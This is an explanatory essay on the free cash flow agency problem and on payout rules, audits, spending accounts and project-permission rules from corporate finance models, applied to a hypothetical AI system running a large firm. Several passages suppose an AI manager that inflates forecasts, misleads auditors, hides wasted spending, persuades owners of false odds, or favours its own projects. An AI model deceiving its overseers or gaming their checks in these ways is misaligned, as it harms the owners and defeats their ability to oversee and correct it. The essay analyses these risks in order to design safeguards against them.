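# Who judges which investments are worth making when the manager knows more

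## Free cash flow and the need for someone to judge projects

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left once it has funded every project worth more than it costs. Economists use the idea to describe a conflict between shareholders and managers in large companies. Shareholders own the company, but managers usually run it and decide each year how much cash to return to shareholders through dividends or share repurchases (the payout) and how much to spend on factories, research or acquisitions (reinvestment). Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers tend to keep too much, and that shareholders gain when something makes managers pay out the free cash flow. DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025), in *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, say his analysis radically changed how economists understand payout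 policy.

Someone has to judge which projects are worth investing in before anyone can say how much cash is free to pay out. The person who knows most about those projects is usually the manager whose spending a demand for payout would limit.

### How the value of a project decides the payout

A dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar in hand, because the owners could put today's dollar to work in the meantime. The yearly return they could earn elsewhere at similar risk is the cost of capital. If it is 10%, then $110 due in one year is worth $100 today, and so is $121 due in two years. To find a project's net present value (NPV), one discounts all its future cash in this way, adds it up and subtracts what the project costs. For a project that costs I and brings in C every year for ever, at a cost of capital r, the sum reduces to a short formula:

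NPV = C/r − I

A project with a positive NPV leaves the owners richer than they would be if the firm had handed them the money. Jensen defined free cash flow as cash flow beyond what the firm needs to fund all projects that have a positive NPV at the relevant cost of capital. He asked how to get managers to give up that cash rather than invest it at a return below the cost of capital or waste it on a badly run organization.

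Suppose a firm has $100m in cash, a cost of capital of 10%, and one possible project, a plant that costs $100m. If the plant will earn $9m a year for ever, its future cash is worth $90m today and its NPV is minus $10m. The plant isn't worth building, so the whole $100m is free cash flow and should go to the owners. If the forecast is $11m a year, the future cash is worth $110m, the NPV is plus $10m, and free cash flow is zero. Only the manager can check the forecast, and raising it by $2m a year removes the duty to pay out any of the cash.

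Each extra $1m a year in the forecast adds $10m to the value of the plant, but the payout drops from $100m to nothing as soon as the forecast passes $10m a year. A manager whose project lies near that line therefore needs only a little optimism to avoid the payout. If the manager forecasts $11m and the truth is $9m, the owners lose $10m of value, while the manager keeps control of $100m. A judge who turns down every project also hurts the owners, since refusing a plant that really would have earned $11m costs them the same $10m.

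The cost of capital and the timing of earnings are open to argument too, as well as the yearly forecast. At a cost of capital of 8%, the plant that earns $9m a year is worth $112.5m and passes the test. At 10%, a plant that earns nothing for ten years and about $28.5m a year after that has the same present value as one that earns $11m a year from the start, but for the first ten years an owner would have no earnings to check the forecast against.

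### The accounting figure of the same name

The free cash flow that many companies publish is a different measure. It is usually cash from operating activities less capital expenditure, according to *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2022), by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The staff note that the figure has no uniform definition. They also warn companies against implying that it is the cash left over for discretionary spending, since many firms owe debt payments and other sums that the calculation does not subtract.

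Companies vary a good deal in how they apply the formula. The National Law Review's *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (2026) examined 238 free cash flow measures reported by 205 S&P 500 companies between January and March 2026. More than half of the measures had only one adjustment to operating cash flow, usually for capital spending. But 307 of the 562 adjustments in the sample were for items other than capital spending, including working capital, acquisitions, restructuring, taxes and litigation.

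Even if every company used one formula, measured free cash flow would still differ from Jensen's in a more basic way. *Consistent Valuation Cash Flow* (Yaari, Nikiforov and colleagues, 2011) calls the measured kind "positive", because it records the cash that flowed in a period, and Jensen's "normative", because it concerns what the firm ought to distribute. Suppose the $100m in the example came from this year's operations. If the firm builds the plant, its accounting free cash flow is zero, whether the plant will earn $9m or $11m a year. A company that spends all its cash on bad projects therefore appears, on this measure, to have nothing to pay out. Jensen's measure deducts only the spending that is worth making, an amount that no line in the accounts shows.

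### What the manager knows and the owners do not

A manager may know more about which projects exist, how good each one is, or which alternatives the manager left out of the proposal. Each advantage undermines a demand for payout in a different way, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

Owners see only the projects that someone brings to them. If a manager fails to mention a good one, the owners receive cash that would have earned more inside the firm. People who favor payouts worry about the opposite case, in which the manager looks for one more proposal whenever cash is about to be paid out. Jensen defines free cash flow as what remains after funding all projects with a positive NPV, so an owner who wants the cash has to argue that no other good project exists, and the manager knows more about the possible projects.

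The $9m and $11m forecasts illustrate knowledge of quality. The manager has seen the engineers' reports and talked to the customers, and the outsider has not. An outsider can sometimes close this gap by paying for an investigation, at least where the facts already exist and the forecast does not rest mainly on judgement.

Omitted alternatives are harder to deal with, because everything in the proposal can be true. Suppose the $100m plant will earn $11m a year, but a smaller plant on the same site would cost $60m and earn $10m. The smaller plant has an NPV of $40m, against $10m for the larger one, and would leave $40m to pay out. The extra $40m of spending adds only $1m a year, worth $10m. An investigator who checks the manager's forecast will find it correct, but if the larger plant is built, the owners will be $30m worse off than with the smaller one.

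Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, studied this form of ignorance. Their judge can verify everything about the project the manager selects but knows nothing about the other projects that were available. Their starting point was merger policy, where a regulator sees the merger a firm proposes and not the ones it passed over. Applied to a chief executive who supervises a junior manager, their analysis suggests that approving every project whose expected return exceeds the cost of capital is not generally best. Of the projects that would be approved, the manager picks the one with the largest private benefit, so a stricter test can push the manager towards one that is better for the owners. But the stricter test sometimes rules out the only good project available. The result matters for free cash flow because even a judge who applies the NPV test correctly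 to each proposal may leave too much money in the firm.

### Why managers may want growth, and whom Jensen relied on to judge

A manager's better information harms the owners only if the manager also wants something different from what they want. Jensen gave several reasons to think that managers want their firms to grow beyond the size that is best for the owners. Growth gives managers control of more resources, and so more power. Their pay also tends to rise with sales. Firms that reward middle managers with promotions more than with yearly bonuses must keep growing to create enough new posts. Jensen also cited Gordon Donaldson's study of twelve large American companies, whose managers seemed to maximize the purchasing power at their disposal rather than the value of the firm. Economists often call this tendency to overinvest "empire building".

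Paying out cash conflicts with all of these motives. It also means that the firm must go to outside investors for its next large project, and they ask questions that the manager could avoid by financing the project from the firm's own cash.

The main problem here is not the difficulty of calculating net present value (NPV). Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, recalls Jensen later remarking that the large body of research on how to compute NPV does not help explain why firms fail to follow the NPV rule.

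Jensen's first answer to who should tell good projects from bad was the capital market. When a firm tries to raise money, investors can evaluate the company, its management and its proposed projects. Investment bankers and analysts do much of this evaluation, and the price reflects what investors will risk of their own money. In the example, investors who expect $9m a year will pay $90m for a claim on all the plant's earnings, which leaves the firm $10m short of the cost. But a firm with free cash flow, like the one with $100m in hand, can avoid this evaluation because it doesn't need to raise money. Jensen argues that competition in the firm's own markets doesn't solve the problem, because it disciplines managers least in activities that earn unusually high returns, and those activities generate most of the free cash flow.

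Jensen's other answer was takeover. According to Stulz, Jensen and Richard Ruback described in 1983 a market in which teams of managers compete for control of companies while shareholders stay passive. Rival managers are well qualified to judge a company's projects because they know the trade. A team that thinks a company is wasting its cash can buy it, cancel the projects and return the money. Jensen's main example was the oil industry of the 1970s and 1980s, where he thought takeovers had done this. By 1993, Stulz writes, Jensen listed four forces that could restrain managers: capital markets, the legal and regulatory system, the markets for the firm's products and inputs, and internal control under the board of directors. He thought boards were doing their part badly.

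These judges can know less than the manager about a particular plant, as long as they are right often enough that bad investments hurt the people who make them. Jensen could assume this more easily than someone writing about artificial intelligence can, because bankers, analysts, directors and rival executives are people with roughly the same abilities as the manager they judge.

### The question for an AI manager

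As far as anyone has reported, no AI system runs a large firm. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a set of trials in which developers and researchers had an AI system manage a small business. Any claim about how an AI manager would invest a large company's cash, including those that follow, is therefore an inference.

What happens to the demand for payout if the manager knows more about the firm's projects than any human judge, can propose more of them than any human can examine, and can argue for them better than any human can argue back? Each of these advantages would weaken the judge in a different way.

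The manager's superior knowledge widens the gap in the $9m and $11m example, and the gap may be impossible to close if the judge could not follow the reasons for the forecast even with all the documents. A large number of proposals also leaves the judge less time for each one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior with too many matters to look into has little time to learn about each one, so she approves what subordinates recommend, including many projects that are not the best for her. If a board can study twenty proposals a year closely and the manager submits two thousand, it can study only one in a hundred.

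A judge who cannot check a forecast can still watch how well the manager defends it, but this helps only if bad projects are harder to defend than good ones. If the manager is skilled enough to argue equally well for either plant, the judge can rely only on the base rate, the share of such proposals that turn out to be worth making. In the example, a good plant gains the owners $10m and a bad one loses them $10m, so approving proposals makes money on average only if more than half of them are good. A manager who can produce attractive bad proposals at will can push the share below half, and the owners then do better to refuse every proposal, including the good ones.

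All of this supposes that the manager wants to overinvest, and a large informational advantage does not imply that. The model of Aghion and Tirole keeps the two apart. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and if she does, she picks her favourite, which brings her a profit of B. The subordinate learns it with probability e. When only the subordinate knows, she accepts the subordinate's favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her own inquiries, her expected profit is

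E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Suppose B is $100m and E is 0.1. If α is 0.8, raising e, the subordinate's chance of being informed, from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the superior's expected profit from $46m to about $75m. If α is 0.2 and e is 0.9, she can expect about $26m. A better-informed subordinate helps her in both cases, and how much depends on α. But the model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, worth something to the superior. An empire builder whose favourite is the $9m plant breaks that assumption, and Aghion and Tirole say that the superior defers only when the two parties' objectives are not too opposed.

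The motives Jensen describes are those of people with salaries, careers and subordinates who expect promotion. An AI system might have none of these motives but could still acquire a bias towards investment. Owners who rated it on sales or assets would reward it for growth, much as pay tied to firm size rewards human managers, and a system trained on the records of human managers might pick up their habits. Cash inside the firm is also useful for almost any plan a manager might have, and Donaldson thought he saw something similar in his twelve companies. How strong the bias would be in an AI manager would have to be tested, because superior ability does not imply either a strong bias or a weak one.

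The kind of rule the owners should want depends heavily on the answer. A conditional payout rule puts Jensen's demand in the form of a rule, requiring the firm to pay out only what good projects do not need. A manager who shared the owners' aims would return the cash unasked and so would hardly need the rule. But a manager who wanted growth, and whose forecasts nobody could check, could satisfy the rule every year while paying out nothing, by claiming that good projects needed all the cash. A fixed payout rule sets the amount in advance, whatever the manager proposes, so nobody has to judge the projects. However, the firm will sometimes have to turn away a plant that really would have earned $11m a year.

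## Payout rules that do not depend on judging projects

Stulz made the case for fixing the payout in advance in an earlier paper, *Managerial Discretion and Optimal Financing Policies* (1990). The firm in his model has many small shareholders, who do not observe its cash flow or what the manager does with it. The manager enjoys investing and always wants to do more. Once the good projects run out, every additional dollar the manager invests makes the shareholders poorer.

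Shareholders would want to leave more money in the firm in years when it had too little cash to fund all its good projects. But only the manager knows which years those are, and a manager who values investment for its own sake will claim a shortage every year. Because shareholders hear the same claim whether or not it is true, they learn nothing from it and ignore it even when the firm really is short of cash.

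The owners can only set how much money the manager controls. They can reduce it by having the firm borrow and commit to fixed payments, or increase it by buying new shares at the start. Either way, they must choose before they know whether cash flow will be high or low. If they leave the manager plenty, the firm will overinvest when cash flow is high, and if they leave little, it will underinvest when cash flow is low. The best they can do is balance these two losses according to how likely each is.

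This arrangement does not get worse as the manager's knowledge grows. The owners ignore everything the manager says about needing funds, so a manager who knows far more or argues better can't talk them out of the payout.

Someone still has to enforce a fixed payout, but the enforcer needs to know very little. *Debt and Seniority* (Hart and Moore, 1994) describes a firm whose earnings and projects are visible to investors but impossible to prove in court. A court could not enforce a contract telling the manager to invest only when a project returns more than it costs, because it could not tell whether the project did. An order to pay out all earnings would fail for the same reason, as would a conditional payout rule. But a court can establish how much money the investors received, so it can enforce a promise to pay them $60m by a certain date. Jensen preferred debt to promises of higher dividends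 because managers can cut a dividend later, while unpaid creditors can take the firm to bankruptcy court.

### What a fixed payout costs

An example with invented figures shows how large the two losses can be. It differs from Stulz's model in that the firm has the same cash every year and its opportunities vary.

Suppose the firm has $100m a year and the manager invests whatever the owners leave. In good years, which are 30% of all years, each dollar invested adds $0.30 of NPV. In bad years only the first $40m earns that gain, and every further dollar loses $0.30. A perfect judge would let the manager invest $100m in good years, gaining $30m, and $40m in bad years, gaining $12m, for an average of $17.4m. If the owners instead take $60m every year, the manager invests $40m and the firm gains $12m every year. With no payout, the firm gains $30m in good years and loses $6m in bad ones, an average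 gain of $4.8m.

Now let a better manager find projects that gain $1.00 per dollar, and leave everything else as it was.

| Average gain per year | Good projects gain $0.30 per dollar | Good projects gain $1.00 per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | $17.4m | $58m |
| Fixed payout of $60m | $12m | $40m |
| No payout | $4.8m | $45.4m |

With the better manager, the owners do best to let the firm keep everything, unless they have a perfect judge. The manager is no more careful with their money than before. In bad years the firm still wastes $18m on projects that should never have started, and the average waste across all years is still $12.6m. But the fixed payout now makes the firm forgo good projects worth an average of $18m a year, up from $5.4m.

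The choice turns on the last $60m of cash. Let p be the chance of a good year, g the gain per dollar on good projects and l the loss per dollar on bad ones. Leaving that $60m with the manager is worth, on average and in millions of dollars,

60 × (p·g − (1 − p)·l)

This comes to minus $7.2m in the first case and plus $5.4m in the second, and it changes sign when g reaches $0.70. Every dollar of the $60m has the same expected value, so the owners never do better by taking only part of it, such as $30m.

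A fixed payout rule therefore works however much more the manager knows, but an able manager gives the owners a reason to abandon it. If an AI manager found much better projects than a human one could, its owners would lose more each year by keeping the rule, and they might drop it even if the manager had never deceived them. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it assumes that losses on bad projects stay the same size. A manager who could do more with good projects might also lose more on bad ones. If bad projects also lost $1.00 per dollar, keeping everything would bring in only $16m a year, and the fixed payout would be better by $24m. If 30% of years are good, the owners should drop the payout only if good projects gain more than about 2.3 times as much per dollar as bad ones lose. They could also keep the limit and pay for an audit whenever the manager asked to exceed it, but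 that would again require someone to judge projects.

### Where the owners get the odds

The owners needed to know how often good years come, and how much good and bad projects earn, to tell that a payout of $60m was better than none. Hart and Moore assume that everyone knows these odds when the firm's debt is set. In practice, owners get much of what they believe about a firm's prospects from its manager.

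Suppose, in the first version of the example, that the manager convinces the owners that good years come 60% of the time, without having to defend any project. The owners will then expect $15.6m a year from leaving all the cash in the firm, against $12m from the fixed payout, so they will drop the payout. Since good years really come 30% of the time, they will get $4.8m a year on average, which is $7.2m less than with the fixed payout.

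The owners are still better placed than if they had to assess every proposal, because they have only one argument to judge and can settle it before the manager has a particular plant to promote. They can also consult people other than the manager, or look at how similar firms have done. In Hart and Moore's model, the person choosing the debt may be a founder about to sell the firm to the public, who wants the highest price for it and won't be running it afterwards. The first large firm under an AI manager would have no similar firms for comparison, and records of human managers might be a poor guide to the investments an AI could find.

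The firm's own history is of limited help to the owners. Under a fixed payout the manager never invests the last $60m, so the owners never find out what it would have earned. If they suspend the payout to find out, they may need more than ten years of results. When the true chance of a good year is 30%, about 15% of ten-year periods will still contain five or more good years, and owners who had been told to expect 60% could easily take that as confirmation.

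Hart and Moore make a similar point with a model in which long-term debt leaves some of the judging to investors. A firm that already owes a lot can raise new money only if lenders expect its total earnings to cover both the old debt and the new. Those earnings combine the returns on the new project with those of the existing business. If the existing business's returns vary so much that the total reveals almost nothing about the project, investors can judge new investments only by their average profitability. The firm should then have no long-term debt if new investments are profitable on average, and as much as possible if they are not.

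Owners also cannot easily improve a fixed rule by allowing exceptions. Hart and Moore note that if renegotiating debt cost nothing, the best plan would be to give the firm so much debt that the manager had to ask creditors' permission for every new investment. They give two reasons why this fails in a large company. First, each small creditor does better by refusing to forgive any debt and hoping the others will. Second, most investors know too little about the firm to tell which requests deserve approval, so they would forgive roughly the same amount each time. Owners could get the same result by setting the debt that much lower from the start, so exceptions are worth having only if whoever grants them can judge the project.

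Owners also need to know how much cash the firm has, because the manager keeps whatever is left after a fixed payout. If the firm in the example really had $160m a year, a payout of $60m would leave the manager with $100m, enough to fund all the bad projects again. In *Managerial discretion and optimal financing policies with cash flow uncertainty*, which builds on Stulz's model, debt no longer controls how much the manager can divert to personal projects if shareholders do not know the firm's average cash flow. The model predicts that firms will borrow less as expected earnings become more uncertain. Overestimating cash flow is dangerous too, since a firm that has promised to pay out more than it earns will default. An AI manager that kept the accounts as well as choosing the projects would have an advantage here that a purely fixed payout does not remove.

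### Why a loyal manager should hold spare cash

Stulz's conclusion depends on the assumption that the manager wants to overinvest. Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions*, also assume that the manager knows more than investors, but their manager is loyal to the existing shareholders and rejects any project with a negative NPV. They conclude that the firm should keep money in reserve.

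In their example, given here in millions of dollars, a firm has no cash and needs $100m for a project. The manager knows which of two equally likely situations the firm is in, but investors do not. In the better situation, the existing business is worth $150m and the project has an NPV of $20m. In the worse one, the business is worth $50m and the project has an NPV of $10m. If the firm sold new shares in both situations, investors would value the old shares at $115m, the average of $170m ($150m + $20m) and $60m ($50m + $10m).

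In the better situation, however, the firm is worth $270m with the new money and the project, and the old shareholders own 115/215 of it, or about $144m. They would have had $150m if the firm had done nothing, so a manager loyal to them passes up a good project rather than sell shares too cheaply. Investors can work this out, so they take any share issue as a sign of the worse situation and value the old shares at only $60m. On average the old shareholders end up with $105m instead of $115m. If the firm had held $100m in the bank, it would have built the project in both situations, so the reserve is worth $10m to them in advance.

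The manager can't solve the problem by telling investors that the firm's prospects are excellent. Every firm would like investors to believe that, so, as Myers and Majluf point out, the statement carries no information unless the manager adds details that investors can check. Providing those details may be expensive and may reveal the firm's plans to its competitors. Some of what managers know is also hard to pass on because it comes from working inside the organization. Myers and Majluf think that even an outside investor as intelligent as the manager would probably know less about the firm. If the manager were more capable than any investor, the gap would presumably be wider, and relying on outside money would cost more.

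In both models outsiders are right to disregard what the manager tells them, but the advice differs because the managers want different things. Stulz's owners should take cash out, while Myers and Majluf would have the firm build up reserves by restricting dividends when it has little to invest in. This matters for the fixed payout because a firm that pays out $60m can try to raise the money again in a good year. Jensen relied on investors to judge the firm's projects at that point. If they know too little to do so, a loyal manager may decline to ask them for money, and the firm loses the good project.

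A weak point in Myers and Majluf's result is its assumption that the old shareholders are passive and leave the new shares to other people. If they adjusted their holdings in response to what the firm did, spare cash would make no difference, and the firm would turn down some good projects even when it had the cash to fund them. Myers and Majluf admitted that they had found no compelling theoretical reason to prefer one assumption to the other. They chose passive shareholders because that assumption explains why share prices fall, on average, when firms announce a new issue.

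Owners who are unsure of the manager's motives can calculate how likely loyalty must be before they should drop the fixed payout. In the first version of the invented example, a loyal manager with no fixed payout would invest the right amount and return the rest, as the perfect judge does, for an average gain of $17.4m. An empire builder with no fixed payout would bring in $4.8m. With the fixed payout, either manager would bring in $12m. The owners should therefore drop it only if they think the chance of a loyal manager is above about 57%. If projects gain $1.00 per dollar, they should drop it whatever the manager's motives. For an ordinary business, then, the choice of payout rule depends a good deal on whether the owners can establish what an AI manager is trying to do.

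Real managers may also fall between the two types. Hu, Yang and Zhu (2025) find in *Optimal Ownership* that three forces affect when a manager invests. Being able to divert some of the firm's cash flow leads the manager to invest too early. But owning shares encourages delay, because the manager bears part of each project's cost, and existing debt usually delays investment too. If owners use debt to fix how much must be paid out by a manager who already tends to wait too long, they will make the underinvestment worse.

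### An honest manager who expects too much

A manager who is loyal to shareholders but too optimistic about the firm can overinvest, as J. B. Heaton modeled in *Managerial Optimism and Corporate Finance* (2002). Such a manager overestimates the firm's projects and so may invest in some with a negative NPV. The same optimism makes the firm's shares seem underpriced, so the manager may also refuse to sell shares to finance a good project. Heaton thus finds the same tradeoff between overinvestment and underinvestment as Stulz, without assuming a conflict of motive or private information.

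*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) tested the idea on the chief executives of Forbes 500 companies, classing them as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce their personal exposure to their own company's risk. Investment by the overconfident executives followed the firm's cash flow significantly more closely, especially in firms that depended on issuing shares. The measure of overconfidence favors Heaton's explanation over empire building, because people who knew they were wasting the company's money would have good reason to sell their own stake in it. The link with cash flow alone does not, because empire builders would spend spare cash too. Some of the executives classed as overconfident may simply have had good news that outsiders lacked.

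Checking an AI manager's honesty would not protect against this kind of optimism. If the manager sincerely forecast $11m a year from the plant that will earn $9m, a test for deception would find nothing wrong. Searching through many projects can produce the same error even when the individual forecasts are unbiased. Suppose ten projects all have a true NPV of zero, and each estimate is equally likely to be $10m too high or $10m too low. The project with the highest estimate will almost always seem to be worth $10m. A careful forecaster can correct for this, but one that did not would recommend worthless projects more confidently the more of them it examined.

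Executives may also overinvest even when they are not empire building. *Firm Investment and Stakeholder Choices* considers a firm whose employees and partners treat its investments as a sign of what top management knows. If a large oil company invests in biofuels, its employees and partners may conclude that its executives have favorable information about biofuels. Executives then have a reason to invest more than the project deserves, and the firm can gain by committing in advance to a maximum investment that holds whatever they learn later.

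A fixed payout limits the damage from an optimistic manager's bad projects, just as it does with an empire builder's. But it also makes the optimist more dependent on outside investors in years with good projects, and an optimist may refuse their money if the price they offer seems too low.

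## Audits, spending accounts and lists of permitted projects

Under Stulz's fixed limit, the owners ignore whatever the manager says about the firm's projects. They may do better if they can check some of it, by paying for an audit or by comparing forecasts with results. Most models of how to do this concern a company's headquarters and the manager of one division, but the same reasoning applies to owners or a board dealing with a chief executive.

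In *The Capital Budgeting Process*, Harris and Raviv (1996) explained company budgets as a response to managers who know more than headquarters and have different goals. In their model, headquarters sets an initial spending limit, which the manager can exceed only at the risk of an audit. The firm ends up investing too little when capital is productive and too much when it is not.

Suppose the right amount to invest in a project is $80m in good conditions and $30m in poor ones, and the manager's spending limit is $50m. A manager who likes to spend will use the whole $50m either way, so in poor conditions the firm spends $20m too much. In good conditions it spends $30m too little, unless the manager asks for more and headquarters pays for an audit to confirm the request. Headquarters will pay only if the extra $30m of investment gains more than the audit costs.

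### A budget that refills

A limit on one project does not cover the projects a manager proposes later. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) extends the model to a manager who keeps finding new projects.

Projects arrive at random, and only the manager knows when one has arrived and how good it is. Each extra dollar invested in a project yields less than the one before, so even a good project has a best size. The manager gets a private benefit of γ from each dollar invested, where γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.25, spending $10m on any project is worth as much to the manager as a $2.5m bonus. Headquarters can't fine the manager, who has no money, and in the basic version it never sees how a project turned out. But it can pay a fixed cost to audit a project and learn its quality with certainty.

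Under certain conditions, the best arrangement combines a spending account with a size threshold. The account refills over time, and the manager can spend it on any project without asking. If the manager claims that a project deserves more than the threshold, headquarters audits it. If the audit confirms the claim, headquarters pays for the whole project and leaves the account untouched. If the claim is false, headquarters empties the account for good.

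The account discourages waste because every dollar the manager spends today is one less to spend later. The balance has to grow at the manager's own discount rate, or the manager won't be willing to wait. Suppose that rate is 12% a year and headquarters audits nothing. If γ is 0.25, spending $10m now is worth $2.5m to the manager. After a year the $10m has grown to $11.2m, and spending it then brings a benefit of $2.8m, which is worth $2.5m today. The manager is therefore indifferent between spending now and waiting, and might as well do what headquarters prefers. If the manager also expects headquarters to pay for some large projects, the balance should grow more slowly, because those projects bring the manager private benefits too.

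This indifference holds only if every project gives the manager the same private benefit per dollar, as Malenko assumes. An AI manager that valued data centers more than factories, for instance, would spend the account on data centers even when a factory was the better investment.

Headquarters pays for audited projects in full because the audit already prevents exaggeration. Charging the account as well would not make the manager more honest and would leave too little money for later projects.

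The threshold comes from comparing the cost of an audit with the loss from going without one. An audit costs the same whatever the size of the project. The loss is greater for a larger project, since the manager has to skimp on it and then has less left for later ones. Above a certain size, headquarters should therefore audit even if the account holds enough to pay for the project. If small projects needed neither approval nor a budget, a manager could avoid the audit by splitting a $100m plant into ten $10m parts. The account prevents this because the money for all ten parts would come out of it.

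Many companies have rules broadly like this. Malenko cites Hoang and colleagues' (2017) survey of 115 firms, 97% of which required central approval for investments above a set size. Divisions made an estimated 40% of capital spending without that approval.

Even with the best spending account, the firm invests too little in projects with a positive NPV when the balance is low, and more than the NPV rule would allow when the balance is high. It overinvests because letting the manager invest is partly a substitute for pay.

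### When audits are expensive or miss bad projects

A manager who knows far more than headquarters would probably make audits more expensive. In all of Malenko's numerical examples, a higher audit cost raised the project size above which headquarters audits and made the manager's spending account refill faster, so the manager made more decisions alone. In *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, Harris and Raviv (1998) likewise found that headquarters delegates more when investigation is expensive. But they assume that the manager's preferences are similar to those of headquarters, which limits the harm from delegating. Owners who couldn't afford to audit an AI manager would have to delegate without knowing whether its preferences were similar to theirs.

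The more an audit costs, the larger a project must be to justify one. Suppose, using invented figures, that unaudited projects waste 10% of what the firm spends on them and that an audit prevents all of that waste. A $2m audit then pays for itself on any project above $20m. If projects become so hard to understand that an audit costs $20m, it pays for itself only above $200m, and auditing a $100m plant is no longer worthwhile.

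Audits can also miss bad projects. If c is the cost of the audit, w the share of spending that is wasted and m the share of the waste that the audit misses, an audit pays on projects larger than

c / (w(1 − m))

If the audit misses half the waste, the two thresholds double, to $40m and $400m. If the manager hides problems so well that the audit misses 95% of the waste, even the $2m audit saves more than it costs only above $400m. More waste lowers the threshold. If half the spending on unaudited projects were wasted, the same audit would save more than it costs above $80m.

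This calculation leaves out how audits affect what the manager proposes. In Malenko's basic model the manager never makes a false claim, because an audit would be certain to expose it. Suppose instead that an audit misses a bad project with probability m. The project costs k, and the account holds B. In the model, the balance times γ measures everything the manager can hope for from the future. A false claim therefore gains γk if the audit misses it and loses γB if it doesn't, so lying pays when

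m·k > (1 − m)·B

If the account holds $20m and the audit has a 10% chance of missing a lie, the manager gains by lying about projects above $180m. At a 50% chance, the threshold falls to $20m. A weak audit thus fails first on the largest projects. Headquarters could put more in the account to give the manager more to lose, but the manager could then also spend more without an audit.

Malenko does allow for a cheap audit that sometimes finds nothing, and headquarters knows when this happens. Headquarters should then use the cheap audit for medium-sized projects and a more expensive, perfect one for the largest. When the cheap audit finds nothing, headquarters still provides some money, but for the larger of these medium-sized projects it makes the manager pay part of the cost from the account, so that a false claim uses up some of the manager's account. An auditor the manager has misled is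 a harder problem, because the auditor reports that a bad project is good. To protect itself, headquarters would have to make the manager contribute to every large project, including the good ones. Much depends on whether other AI systems can serve as auditors.

The threat of emptying the account works only if the manager cares about future budgets. A manager who doesn't care has nothing to lose, so a false claim is worth making if there is any chance the auditor will miss it. Such a manager would also spend the whole account on the first project available. Even a manager who cares somewhat about the future may be too impatient. One who discounts it at 100% a year will wait only if the balance doubles every year.

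An executive close to retirement may care little about later budgets. By inference, the same might be true of an AI manager whose owners planned to replace it with a newer system, or one that ranked a single project above all later ones. The size of the account still limits how much such a manager can waste, but the account then controls spending no better than Stulz's fixed limit.

### Choosing from a list of permitted projects

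Even a free and perfect audit would not reveal the alternatives a manager left out, so Armstrong and Vickers favor a test stricter than a positive NPV. How strict it should be depends on how many projects the manager can choose from.

In one model, the owners announce in advance which projects they permit, and the manager picks one. The best rule sets a higher minimum NPV for projects the manager likes more. Raising the minimum slightly above zero rules out only projects worth almost nothing to the owners, and it may lead the manager to choose a better one. This gain is larger for the kinds of project the manager likes most, because when a favorite is banned, the manager may switch to any of the less-liked alternatives.

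One of their examples is easy to put in dollars. Suppose a project's NPV is equally likely to be anything from minus $100m to plus $100m, and is unrelated to the manager's private benefit. That benefit, u, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The number of projects available varies at random around an average of μ (it follows a Poisson distribution). The best minimum NPV, in millions of dollars, is then

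100 × μu / (4 + μu)

The table compares the owners' average gain under this rule with their gain if they approve any project with a positive NPV.

| Average number of projects | Approve any positive NPV | Best permission rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $32m | $33m |
| 20 | $50m | $83m |
| 200 | $50m | $98m |

Under the ordinary NPV test, the owners gain nothing when the manager finds 200 projects instead of 20. The manager picks a favorite from a longer list of acceptable projects, which is worth $50m on average. The best rule gives the owners most of the benefit of the longer list, but it leaves the manager very little choice. With 200 projects, it permits the manager's favorite kind of project only if the project is worth at least $98m. If an AI manager could find ten times as many projects as a human one, the owners should therefore make the test much stricter.

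The owners can do nearly as well without knowing what the manager likes. With 20 projects on average, they gain $81m by setting a single minimum of about $71m for all of them. But they need a good estimate of how many projects there are. If they set the minimum at $71m and there are only two on average, they gain about $22m, less than the $32m from the ordinary NPV test. A manager who wanted a laxer rule would have good reason to tell them that projects were scarce.

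Armstrong and Vickers note that a manager never gains from inventing extra proposals under a permission rule, because the rule considers only the project the manager chooses. If the owners instead asked to see several projects and picked the best, the manager could make up an inferior alternative to set beside the favorite. The permission rule's advantage would matter with an AI manager that could write a convincing proposal in seconds.

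The rule is harder to keep because, when the manager reports that nothing qualifies, the owners know there may still be a project worth $60m and will be tempted to allow it. If the manager expects them to give in, the minimum has no effect. The rule may also discourage the manager from looking for projects. Armstrong and Vickers show that when finding projects takes effort, the owners may do best to permit some that are bad for them, so that the manager has more reason to search.

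### A rule for owners who do not know the odds

Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, look for a rule that owners could use without any idea of how many projects exist or how good they are. They define the owners' regret as the value of the best available project minus what the owners can expect to get under the rule. The best rule minimizes the largest possible regret. As with a permission rule, the owners can verify whatever the manager proposes but can't see what the manager holds back.

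Suppose projects are worth between zero and $100m to the owners, and the manager's favorite is worth $50m to them. The manager may also have a project that is worth $100m to the owners but brings the manager no benefit. If the manager can propose only one project, the owners face a regret of $50m if they approve the favorite when the better project exists, or if they reject it when it is the only project. No rule can guarantee a smaller regret.

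If the manager can propose two projects, the owners can halve their worst-case regret. They approve the favorite with a probability of one half if the manager proposes it alone, and toss a coin between the two projects if the manager proposes both. The manager gets the favorite half the time either way, so he loses nothing by revealing the better project. The owners expect $25m when there is one project and $75m when there are two, so their regret is $25m in both cases.

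Guo and Shmaya prove that the owners can limit their regret to $25m whatever projects the manager has. The owners approve a project proposed alone if it is worth at least $75m, and otherwise approve it with a probability that is lower for less valuable projects. Allowing more than two proposals does not reduce the maximum regret.

This guarantee holds however many projects the manager knows about, which makes it attractive when the manager is much better informed than the owners. The owners can also ignore the manager's arguments, since they gain nothing from hearing more than the verifiable proposals. But they must know what each proposed project is worth. The guarantee no longer holds if the manager can pass off the plant that will earn $9m a year as one that will earn $11m.

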